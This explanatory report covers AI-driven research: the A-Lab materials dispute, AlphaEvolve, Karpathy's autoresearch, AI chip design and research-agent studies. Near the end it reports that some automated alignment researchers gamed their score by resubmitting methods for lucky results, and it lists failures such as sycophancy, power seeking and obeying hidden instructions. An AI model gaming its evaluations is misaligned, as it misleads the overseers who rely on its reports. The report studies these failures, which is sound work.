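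They looked most closely at 36 compounds that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, and found four kinds of error:

- In 24 cases, there was no evidence for the orderly arrangement of atoms that would have distinguished the predicted compound from a known one.
- In 18 cases, the calculated pattern fitted the measurement very badly, often missing strong peaks.
- In 8 cases, the structure used in the analysis was different from the predicted one.
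- In 3 cases, the compound was correctly identified but other researchers had already reported it.

Many of the compounds had more than one of these problems, and only CaFe₂P₂O₉ had none.

The most common error comes from the way computers represent crystals. In the predicted form of Mg₃NiO₄, magnesium and nickel atoms each have their own fixed positions, but in a known family of materials they share the same positions at random. Disordered crystals like these are hard to simulate because a calculation has to put a whole atom at each position, so the Materials Project lists only ordered versions. A database search can therefore report a compound as new when chemists have known its disordered version for decades.

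For Mg₃NiO₄, the measurement can distinguish the ordered crystal from a disordered mixture. The ordered crystal would produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, and the A-Lab's pattern does not have one. Leeman and colleagues also checked the spacing of the atoms. The repeating unit measures 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and in a random mixture it should lie in between, in proportion to the amount of nickel. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, which corresponds to about one nickel atom for every three of magnesium, as expected for a disordered mixture of the starting ingredients.

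X-rays cannot show whether some other compounds are ordered or disordered. Tin and antimony atoms, for example, scatter X-rays so similarly that the two versions look almost the same. Leeman and colleagues think five of the A-Lab's products were disordered compounds that chemists had described in the 1980s. These compounds are related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

They reconstructed the measurements from published graphs, which is less accurate than using the original data, and they do not claim that their alternative fits are final. These limits matter more for the badly fitting patterns than for the missing order, because it was up to the A-Lab team to show that the order existed.

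About two years after the original paper, *Nature* published *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write that they had meant the materials were new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They reanalysed the remaining 40 reported successes by hand and confirmed 36, while the other four were inconclusive. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. (These are not the same 36 compounds that Leeman and colleagues examined.) The paper's new title uses "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

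The correction withdraws the claim of discovery, and the revised paper adds that many of the targets, or compounds very close to them, had appeared in earlier experimental reports. It does not concede that the A-Lab mostly misidentified its products. But it counts a disordered version of a target as a success, so for a compound like Mg₃NiO₄ the two sides can disagree about whether the experiment worked even when they agree about what it produced.

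The evidence from the badly fitting patterns is disputed. Szymanski and colleagues say that for each of the 36 confirmed successes, they could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. Independent reviewers checked this reanalysis, which makes it more credible than the original automated one. Measurements with other instruments would be more convincing still, and Szymanski and colleagues recommend that future laboratories add electron microscopy and mass spectrometry.

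The X-ray program also serves as the A-Lab's grader, since it determines whether a recipe has worked. Szymanski and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train part of it to make the calculated pattern match the measured one. A program trained this way can become very good at fitting the structure it is given without checking whether another structure would fit equally well. If developers trained a larger model on such scores, it would learn the grader's mistakes along with the chemistry.

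The same problem may affect MatterGen, because part of its training data came from the Materials Project. A generator trained on ordered crystals will tend to produce ordered crystals, and comparing its output with a database that lacks disordered ones could make that output look more novel than it is.

The A-Lab is still running. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, writes that it now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, and that an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiments. When a rack jams or an ingredient runs out at night, a graduate student gets a message and tries to fix the problem from bed. People still decide what to investigate and check the results, and the dispute suggests that checking can take much longer than the experiments.

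### Counting discoveries

In January 2026, *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) repeated a popular claim that researchers who use AI discover 44% more materials. It credited the figure to Cypris R&D Intelligence but did not name a study or say what counted as a discovery, so the figure should carry no weight in that form. The A-Lab's results could be described as 41 discoveries, 36 successful syntheses or no discoveries, depending on the definition, even though they came from a single laboratory whose measurements anyone could inspect. A percentage that covers many researchers needs at least a definition and a description of the comparison group.

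Even an accurate count of new materials would be a poor measure of progress. Joseph Krause, the head of Radical AI, told Rock-Torcivia that processing and manufacturing are the biggest bottleneck and account for most of the 10 to 20 years that a new material takes. Faster discovery alone would not shorten that stage, which his company has not yet reached.

### Language models in the laboratory

Language models can add knowledge that a statistical model of one reaction lacks, because they can read recipes and apply them to materials nobody has tried. Zhiling Zheng, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, has tested this on metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals made of metal atoms connected by organic molecules called linkers. Some of these crystals can collect drinking water from air. Chemists can change the linkers in millions of ways, far more than anyone could test.

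WashU reports that Zheng's team trained language models on about 4,000 changes to linkers from the scientific literature. AI agents then filtered the possibilities using chemical constraints and tested them in computer simulations. They found ten candidates that should collect water better than the leading aluminium-based materials.

In this case the language model itself learned from what chemists had already published. The simulation scores were used to select candidates, and nothing in WashU's account indicates that they changed the model's weights. In the terms used for the NanoGPT speedrun, this is fine-tuning followed by a search. Zheng proposes a system that would practise and learn from its mistakes, as a graduate student does. That would be training on scores. The ten candidates remain predictions until somebody makes them and measures how much water they hold.

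Researchers rarely publish failed experiments, so a model trained on the literature gets little information about where recipes stop working. A laboratory that records every experiment could fill this gap, and Radical AI says it keeps all its failures and uses them in its predictions. The company can make and examine more than 25 alloys a day. Its scientists still help analyse and label data, and its tests of how alloys stretch and break are only partly automated.

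Prominent AI researchers founded Periodic Labs in 2025 to build a self-driving laboratory, according to Rock-Torcivia. The company wants to bring language models and laboratories closer together. Its founders include Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT. *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, summarises in its headline his view that AI should go into the laboratory after mathematics. The article appeared a few days after OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, some with formal proofs that a computer can check. A claim about a new crystal has no such check, as the A-Lab's critics showed, so a company that trains on laboratory results first needs measurements it can trust. Fedus's statement does not establish that a model has already learned from laboratory experiments.

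Developers can avoid the laboratory by using reinforcement learning on chemistry problems that a program can score. If the scores came from physical experiments instead, PoLARIS would need about 107 days of continuous work at its current speed to produce the 25,600 scores that Lin and colleagues assume for a typical run, and the A-Lab would need more than three years. A company that wants to train a language model with physical experiments therefore needs many laboratories running in parallel, or a training method that can learn from far fewer experiments.

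## Searching for better training algorithms and chips

A computer can often score a program within minutes, while a self-driving laboratory may need an hour or more to score one recipe. Engineers also describe circuits in code, so the same kind of search can improve both training algorithms and chips.

### How the search works

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that shortened Gemini's training, is the main example of evolutionary search with a language model. The user supplies a starting program, with markers around the parts that may change, and an "evaluate" function that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. The starting program can be crude as long as it runs. As Novikov and colleagues describe it, the system then repeats five steps:

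1. Pick one program from the pool as the parent and a few others as inspiration.
2. Build a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's instructions.
3. Ask a language model for a change to the parent.
4. Apply the change and run the new program through the evaluate function.
5. Add the program and its score to the pool.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains an image classifier. The parent program labels 86.2% of test images correctly, and the prompt also contains an earlier program that scored 79.6%. The model proposes doubling the number of blocks in the network from three to six and changing the optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts the weights. Either idea may be wrong, but the evaluate function trains the new classifier and measures its accuracy, so a bad guess only wastes some computing time.

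If the system always picked the highest-scoring program as the parent, the pool would soon fill up with near-copies of it. To avoid this, AlphaEvolve borrows from two older methods. Island models keep several populations that evolve mostly separately. MAP-Elites groups programs by some characteristic, such as length, and keeps the best one in each group. A long program that scores 70 can then survive alongside a short one that scores 80, and an idea from the long program may later raise the short one's score to 85.

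When tests are slow, the user can screen candidates with a quicker test first. Suppose a full test takes an hour and a quick one takes a minute. Running the full test on 1,000 candidates would take 1,000 hours. Running the quick test on all of them and the full test on only the best 100 would take about 117 hours. However, the quick test may reject a candidate that would have done well in the full one.

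The first version of AlphaEvolve combined two language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash made many quick proposals, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro made occasional better ones. FunSearch, Google DeepMind's earlier system from 2023, used small models and needed millions of proposals to improve 10 to 20 lines of code. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and can change hundreds of lines. It also improves with better language models, while FunSearch did not benefit from larger ones.

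People still decide what counts as better. Novikov and colleagues wrote in their 2025 announcement that most of the mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts spending many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring until the system produced valid solutions. Both accounts can be true, because finding out what an evaluate function leaves out takes much longer than writing the first version.

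### From a 23% faster routine to a 1% shorter training run

AlphaEvolve made a matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster. A kernel is a small program that an AI chip runs over and over. This speedup cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, because the rest of the training took as long as before.

These two figures are enough to estimate the kernel's share of training time, f. If the kernel now runs at 1.23 times its old speed, the fraction of training time saved is

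f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.187 × f

Setting this equal to 0.01 gives f = 0.053, so the kernel took up about 5% of training time. (If "23% faster" means 23% less time, the share is 4.3%.) Eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would therefore have shortened training by only about 5%. Matrix multiplication as a whole normally takes up far more of training time than that, so this kernel presumably handles only some of it.

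A 1% saving can still be valuable, since it would free 10,000 chip-days on a run that occupies 10,000 chips for 100 days. According to the announcement, the search also took days of automated experiments, where experts would have needed weeks. The time saved on this work may matter more than the 1% if engineers have many kernels to tune. AlphaEvolve sped up another kernel, for an operation called attention, by up to 32.5%, but Novikov and colleagues do not say how much training time this saves.

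AlphaEvolve also improved the way Google assigns jobs to computers in its data centres. A computer can run out of memory while it still has unused processor capacity, which VentureBeat describes as "stranded resources". AlphaEvolve found a simple rule that reduces this waste, recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google had already used the rule for over a year when it announced the result in May 2025. The rule is ordinary, readable code, so engineers can understand and correct it.

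AlphaEvolve's record in multiplying 4 × 4 matrices is separate from the faster kernel, which came from dividing up the work differently and didn't require a new method of multiplication. The usual method for 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4 × 4 matrices. AlphaEvolve got this down to 48 for matrices of complex numbers by evolving a program that searches for such methods. The successful version of that program was 15 changes away from the starting one.

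In an update from May 2026, Novikov and colleagues write that Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to design its AI chips (TPUs). In two days, the system found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, while earlier efforts by people had taken months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. This suggests that Klarna's program had a lot of room for improvement, whereas Google's engineers had already optimised Gemini's training heavily. Google Cloud made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026, according to a note added to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's (2025) product announcement.

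Google and its customers supplied all of these figures. *CodeEvolve* (2025) provides the most direct outside check, though of the method rather than the figures. It presents an open-source system of the same kind that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. The system also beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems with the same budget. So the approach does not depend on Google's own models. The savings in Google's data centres are harder to check from outside because the code and machines are private.

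The grader has to check correctness as well as speed, because a fast program is useless if it gives wrong answers. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the system to a form of encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Only correct programs with top scores go back into the pool. Estimating each program's running time would take fewer resources than timing it on a real chip, but the search could then find programs that were fast only according to the estimate.

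### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released a much simpler search. Karpathy (2026) gives a research agent a small but working program for training a language model and leaves it to experiment overnight. The agent edits the code, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit only if the result improved. Then it tries another edit, always starting from the current best program instead of drawing on a pool of programs.

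The score is bits per byte, which measures how well the small model predicts text it has not seen. It is roughly the number of bits a compression program would need to store each character using the model's predictions, so lower is better.

*‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy ran an agent for two days, during which it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, a success rate of just under 3%. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, the model trained 11% faster.

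The test on a larger model matters because chance can make a useless change look good. Suppose the scores from repeated runs of the same program have a standard deviation of 0.001, and an agent tries 700 changes that have no effect. The luckiest one will look about 0.003 better than average. An agent that keeps every apparent improvement would collect several flukes. Changes that still help on another model are less likely to be flukes, but the 11% is the total for all 20 changes, so some of them may contribute nothing.

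*AutoScientists* (2026) describes teams of agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, that worked on the same task. They first ran the unchanged program to measure the noise, then lowered the score by 1.7%, from 0.99476 to 0.97769. One change they kept cut a repeated calculation in the optimiser from five rounds to four. It improved the score by only 0.00108, which is hard to tell from luck without a good estimate of the noise.

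Another change removed one of the small model's eight layers. The model lost 8% of its weights but completed 14.4% more training steps in the same time. That helps in a five-minute run, but in a run that lasts for weeks, losing the layer might hurt the model more than the extra steps help. Karpathy's proposal for large laboratories takes into account that a search finds what works under the conditions of its test. Many agents would tune small models, and the best ideas would then be tried on larger and larger ones. He acknowledges that this is much more complex than his own set-up, in which the agent worked with only 630 lines of code.

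Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, which companies have used for years to tune AI models automatically. AutoML programs usually use random variation or an evolutionary algorithm to choose what to try. Karpathy replied that the older methods are far weaker, because his agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet.

The disagreement depends partly on how much freedom the search has. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) uses Karpathy's task in two forms. In one, the language model can rewrite the whole training program, and in the other it can only choose values for 14 settings. The critics' comparison fits the second form well, since classical methods were built for lists of settings. Karpathy's reply applies to the first, where the model can try ideas that nobody has listed. A third approach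 in the study, Centaur, combines a language model with a classical algorithm.

### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

AlphaEvolve and autoresearch produce code that a person can read. Google DeepMind has also automated part of AI research without a language model, by training a neural network to serve as the update rule in reinforcement learning. The update rule determines how an agent's weights change after it receives rewards. (An agent here is usually a small network that plays a game.)

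Researchers normally write these rules by hand. A simple one keeps an estimate of the reward to expect and corrects it after each attempt:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (reward − old estimate)

The number k sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the reward is always 10 and the estimate starts at 0. After one attempt, the estimate is 1 if k is 0.1 and 2 if k is 0.2. The estimate approaches 10 faster with the larger value, so a program that compared the two would raise k. If the rewards varied at random, a large k would make the estimate jump around, and the program would lower k. A program can therefore learn k by measuring how well agents do with different values, and the best value depends on the environments the agents train in.

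Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, learned the entire rule instead of a single number. They used a second neural network, the meta-network, which takes an agent's predictions and rewards and works out a loss, the quantity that the agent's next update should reduce. At the start the meta-network's weights are random, and so is the rule. Training then involves two kinds of update. If w stands for an agent's weights and m for the meta-network's,

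new w = w − a × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

new m = m + b × (slope of the agent's later performance with respect to m)

where a and b are small numbers. The agent's update reduces the loss, as in ordinary training. The meta-network's update asks how a slightly different rule would have changed the agent's weights, and whether the agent would then have earned more reward. Oh and colleagues combined these signals from a large population of agents, each in its own environment, so that the rule would not suit only one game.

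A hand-written rule usually specifies what an agent should predict, such as future reward. Oh and colleagues also had the agents make predictions with no fixed meaning, and the meta-network learned how to use them. Some of these turned out to predict large rewards, or how random the agent's choices would soon be.

The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari video games. The researchers tested it on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of games it had not trained on. They then added these collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on three more unfamiliar games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the learned rules beat the best existing ones on some benchmarks and were competitive on others, and that more varied training environments produced better rules. The results on unfamiliar games are the most convincing, because a learned rule has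 an advantage over a hand-written one in the games it was trained on.

A few years earlier, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had called it an open question whether automated methods could find alternatives to basic concepts like the value of a situation. The newer work is good evidence that they can, at least in games, but it doesn't show whether a learned rule would also be better for training language models. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the program has to trace how each change to the rule affects the updates of many agents.

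A rule in the form of a neural network is also harder to inspect than a few lines of equations. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of finding such rules, including one in which a language model proposes them as code, which researchers could at least read.

### Rewriting circuits

Chip designers first write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what a circuit should do. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*, synthesis software then turns the code into logic gates, other tools place the gates and route the wires between them, and engineers check timing and behaviour before manufacturing. They repeat these steps to balance power, performance and area (PPA).

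A language model can help by rewriting the RTL code so that a smaller or faster circuit does the same job. For example, a circuit that calculates a × b + a × c needs two multipliers and an adder. The expression a × (b + c) gives the same result with only one multiplier, and multipliers take up much more space than adders.

Even this simple rewrite can go wrong. If b and c are 8-bit numbers, each can be as large as 255, but their sum can reach 510, which needs 9 bits. A circuit that kept only 8 bits of the sum would fail whenever b + c went above 255. Testing would quickly reveal that error, but others appear only for rare inputs. Two 32-bit inputs have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, and checking them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. Verification tools can avoid checking every combination by mathematically comparing the logic of the original and rewritten circuits.

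AlphaEvolve's first contribution to a TPU was a rewrite of this kind, which removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised. The new version had to pass verification, and the TPU's designers checked it before Google included it in an upcoming chip.

### OpenAI's work on its own chip and AMD's

OpenAI described similar work in detail in late 2026. Its engineers began using the o3-mini model in early 2025 to help design Jalapeño, the company's first chip for running AI models. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and produced its result in one clock cycle instead of two. The team estimates that, over the whole project, the models' changes reduced logic area by about 13% in the vector unit, which performs many calculations in parallel, and by about 10% in the matrix unit.

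These percentages apply to two parts of the chip. If the two parts together made up half of the chip's area, for example, the whole chip would shrink by 5 to 6.5%. OpenAI says that the changes worked in the manufactured chip, which is good evidence that the circuits function correctly. The savings are the team's own estimate, and OpenAI does not say how much its engineers would have saved in the same time without the models.

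OpenAI also reports improvements of up to 14% on circuits for AMD's flagship graphics processor, over designs that were already heavily optimised. The figure combines power, performance and area in a way OpenAI does not explain, so it doesn't mean that the processor is 14% smaller or 14% faster. OpenAI describes the result as about a year of progress in under five months. Tom's Hardware points out in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* that OpenAI has not disclosed which models did the work.

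OpenAI says AMD verified single-digit percentage gains in key parts of AMD's next flagship central processor. This is closer to outside confirmation than the figures for Jalapeño, but it is still OpenAI's account, and OpenAI does not say that AMD verified the 14%. OpenAI also says AMD has included some of the graphics changes in a design it sent for manufacturing. Mistakes at that stage are expensive, so AMD presumably tested the changes first.

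### Scoring models on two open processors

OpenAI compared its models by testing them on PicoRV32 and Ibex, two small processors with public designs. In one task, a model received the existing design and tried to increase the number of instructions the processor completes per second. In the other, it received only written requirements and some templates, and had to design the processor itself.

A design scored zero if it failed a check in simulation or used more than 16 times the original area. OpenAI ran the remaining designs on test programs that the models had not seen and estimated their speed as

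instructions per second = (geometric mean of instructions per clock cycle) × (clock cycles per second)

Suppose the original processor completes 0.30 instructions per cycle at 100 million cycles per second, or 30 million instructions per second. A new design that completes 0.45 per cycle but runs at only 80 million cycles per second reaches 36 million, a gain of 20%. OpenAI gave a score of 1.0 to the best speed it observed for each processor. If that speed was 60 million, the new design would score 0.6.

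The evaluation covered 9,881 scored runs. With about 112,000 tokens (pieces of text) per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average on both processors, and GPT-6.1 Sol did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The averages include failed runs, so they reflect both reliability and design quality. A model that produces the best design half the time and otherwise fails gets the same average as one that always produces a design half as fast.

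All five models scored higher when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved an existing one. OpenAI's explanation is that the requirements let the models drop features of the original processors, such as performance counters, that do little to speed up the test programs. The generous area limit also favored designs that would be too large for many products, whereas the work on Jalapeño aimed to save area. OpenAI suggests requiring the missing features, tightening the area limit and measuring timing on a more realistic layout. The test is therefore more useful for comparing OpenAI's models than for predicting how they would perform in a commercial project.

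### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

An earlier case shows how hard it can be to establish that AI has improved on existing methods. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published a paper in *Nature* on arranging the large blocks of a chip. They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to place one block at a time, with a reward based on estimates of wire length and crowding. They claimed that it could produce layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human engineers, and Google used it for its TPUs.

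Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California San Diego tried to reproduce the method. They reported in 2023 that older approaches often gave better results. One of these was simulated annealing, which makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it accepts. Igor Markov, another chip-design researcher, argued that the *Nature* paper left out important details and relied on weak comparisons.

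Google's researchers replied that the San Diego team had not first trained the network on other chips, as the method requires, and had used far less computing. They also pointed out that several generations of TPUs contain layouts made with the method. This use is strong evidence that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, but it doesn't show that they were better than those a well-tuned older method would have produced. That would take a comparison on the same chips with similar amounts of computing. Judging OpenAI's results with AMD would take the same kind of comparison.

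### GPT-Synopsys

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement with Synopsys, one of the main makers of chip-design software, to develop a specialised model called GPT-Synopsys. *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys* says the model will learn to run Synopsys's tools as an expert engineer would, interpret their output and use it to improve a design. Engineers would set a goal, such as lower power use, and review the result. The companies say they will not train the model on customers' data. They have not given a release date.

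General-purpose models can already operate these tools, as the work for AMD showed, but OpenAI plans to train a model to use them well. It could fine-tune the model on examples from experts, or use the tools as graders in reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls the tools "trusted evaluators", which would fit reinforcement learning, but the companies have not said which method they will use.

### Which model improves

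In most of this work, the model doing the search does not change. Karpathy's agent, for example, improves a different and much smaller model. GPT-Synopsys would be an exception, as was the model that Si and colleagues trained on the speedrun. In Oh and colleagues' work, training improves the update rule itself, which developers can then use to train new agents.

A search can still speed up the training of models used in later searches, as the faster kernel did for Gemini. Because AlphaEvolve works better with better language models, it may find improvements with a new Gemini that it missed with the old one. So far the gains have been small. If every new generation found a way to cut training time by another 1%, ten generations would cut it by a little under 10%. For the loop to speed up, each generation would have to find larger savings than the one before, even though the easiest ones would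 already be gone.

Chip designs made with AI's help take longer to benefit AI development than software improvements do, because companies have to manufacture and install the chips. OpenAI started using o3-mini to help design its Jalapeño chip in early 2025 and plans a broad rollout in 2027. By then, the models running on the chip will be several generations newer than the one that first helped design it.

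## Research agents that carry out whole projects

Before AlphaEvolve and Karpathy's agent started searching, people chose the problem and wrote the program that would score the answers. Besides searching for answers, a whole research project includes choosing a question, thinking of a method, deciding which experiments are worth running, interpreting the results and explaining them to others.

Research agents now attempt all of these steps. They are good at writing code and running experiments, but they often misjudge which ideas to pursue and whether they have answered the question.

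### Six days on an unpublished question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests research agents on two questions that human researchers had already spent months on. The researchers had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published them, so the agents could not find the answers online. Each agent had to produce a paper good enough for the same conference, and researchers who wrote the original paper graded it. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

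Some developers have instead sent AI-written papers to ordinary peer review. In 2025, one of three papers by an agent called AI Scientist-v2 passed review for a conference workshop. But a developer can submit many papers and mention only those that pass, and reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees reached different decisions on roughly a quarter of them.

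One of the two questions concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. The predictions can become unreliable when new data differ from the model's training data, for instance because a hospital starts to treat older patients. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had to design a detector for such changes. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, extra credit for GPUs, and a computer with internet access.

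People had chosen the questions, so the agents began by reading the literature and proposing answers. The literature reviews in both projects impressed the human authors, who also found that the agents' first ideas resembled their own.

The engineering went well too. Four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found and fixed the fault. Across the two projects, the agents ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to solve only one technical problem for them, a bug in the software that connected the model to its tools. Before the experiment, nine of eleven colleagues had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

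The agent was much worse at interpreting its results. It looked for signals inside the prediction model that would reveal a change in the data, and dropped each idea after an unsuccessful experiment. It then committed to the conclusion that such signals do not help, 40 hours earlier than planned. Both agents rejected ideas on the basis of small datasets, some of them artificial or hand-picked.

Small experiments can miss a real effect. Suppose a detector is right 70% of the time, while guessing is right half the time. On ten datasets, the detector would typically be right seven times, but guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time. On a hundred datasets, guessing would get 70 or more right less than once in 10,000 attempts. An agent that gives up on an idea after the smaller test has learned very little about whether the idea works.

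Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called the step from a few failed signals to a general conclusion "a huge leap". An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper had already raised the same objection, that six failed measures do not rule out others. The agent went through ten rounds of AI review, and each ended in a weak rejection. It mostly responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats, although it needed better experiments. It finished with more than half of its language-model budget left.

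The agent was better at catching narrow mistakes. When a test on a second model seemed to reverse its finding, the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error.

The finished paper exceeded the page limit and was hard to follow, even though the researchers had asked for a clearer rewrite. Nguyen gave it 1 out of 6, a strong rejection. The other agent's paper, on the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, received 2. That agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent tried to make its results look better than they were. Both started with more impressive claims and dropped them when the experiments failed.

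Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approaches. But the AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms, so bias alone probably doesn't explain them. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the projects using OpenAI's own agent software, Codex, it failed in nearly all the same ways. Companies have since released more capable models, which Kirgis and colleagues plan to test.

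### Devising a method with a score to aim for

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) also used Claude Opus 4.8 in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, with much better results. Their agents, which they call automated alignment researchers, looked for ways to train a language model to stop ten kinds of bad behaviour, or alignment failures, including agreeing with a user's false beliefs, lying under pressure, seeking power, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

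For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the results so far, chose a method and described it in a short paper. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent's program then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks.

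For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to increase the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each benchmark, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, and if one benchmark does not improve, the geometric mean is zero. A method therefore could not succeed by working only on the easiest benchmark. The evaluation also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

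For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also helped in almost all tests where another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

Chen and colleagues then asked 28 human researchers for ideas. All had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and they supplied 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the failures, no human idea both improved the score and preserved the model's other abilities.

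Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not see their scores and revise their methods. The agents scored about 150 methods per failure and kept the best, which also favours lucky results. A researcher who learned that a method had made the model worse at mathematics might have fixed the method with a small change. A fairer test would give people the same number of attempts, or compare their ideas with each agent's first proposal.

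However, each agent cost only about $4 an hour to run, not counting the GPUs or the literature survey, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost roughly $130. Even if experts would do better with the same number of attempts, the agents could still produce useful methods for experts to refine.

Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs a human idea as a starting point and let 30 others choose their own direction, and the two groups performed about equally well. But all the runs drew on the same kind of literature survey, and people had already chosen the problem and the benchmarks. The experiment therefore tested whether human ideas help agents find a method, and the agents may still need help choosing a problem.

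The agents' methods were mostly conventional. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, 98% of them built on a known approach by training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. An AI judge gave the winning method 39 points for novelty and the human ideas 36. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that the judge found novel, the new winner did much better in the conversation tests for power seeking but worse in those for sycophancy. So a lack of originality does not seem to have held the agents back much on this task.

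In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It could create training data but not new training methods. After about 60 hours, its best dataset, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agent was optimising this score, so the result is weaker evidence than the tests on benchmarks it had not seen. The result also covers only the ten failures. As in Karpathy's autoresearch, only the models under test were trained.

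Both studies used Opus 4.8, so the model's general ability can't explain why it did so much better in one than in the other. Chen and colleagues' agents received a score after each half-hour of training and used it to decide which methods to keep. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide what would count as an answer and whether a failed experiment was a reason to abandon an idea. People had made the corresponding decisions for Chen and colleagues' agents when they selected and checked the benchmarks.

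Many questions in AI safety have no such benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents could produce convincing safety research with serious errors that neither they nor people notice. Developers would then trust an unsafe model, even if no agent had tried to deceive them. Chen and colleagues' results do not address this danger, and the researchers expect slower progress on failures that appear only over days of work. Their agents needed supervision even on the easier task, because 2.4% of the agents' methods involved cheating, usually by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a lucky score.

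### Ranking hypotheses for the laboratory

An AI can propose more hypotheses than biologists have time to test. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) presents a Google system that tries to put the most promising ones first. A scientist describes a research goal, some agents generate and review hypotheses, and a ranking agent compares the hypotheses in a tournament.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which are best known from chess. Each new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200. Two hypotheses then compete, and the ranking agent decides which is better. The highest-ranked ones go through a simulated debate of several turns, while the others get a shorter comparison to save computing. In the standard Elo system, the expected result for hypothesis A against hypothesis B is

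E = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

and after the match

new rating of A = old rating of A + K × (result − E)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how quickly ratings change. Suppose a new hypothesis meets one rated 1400. Its expected result is 0.24, so with K = 32 a win would add about 24 points and a loss would cost about 8. Good hypotheses rise quickly, and the system can draw on the results when it generates new ones.

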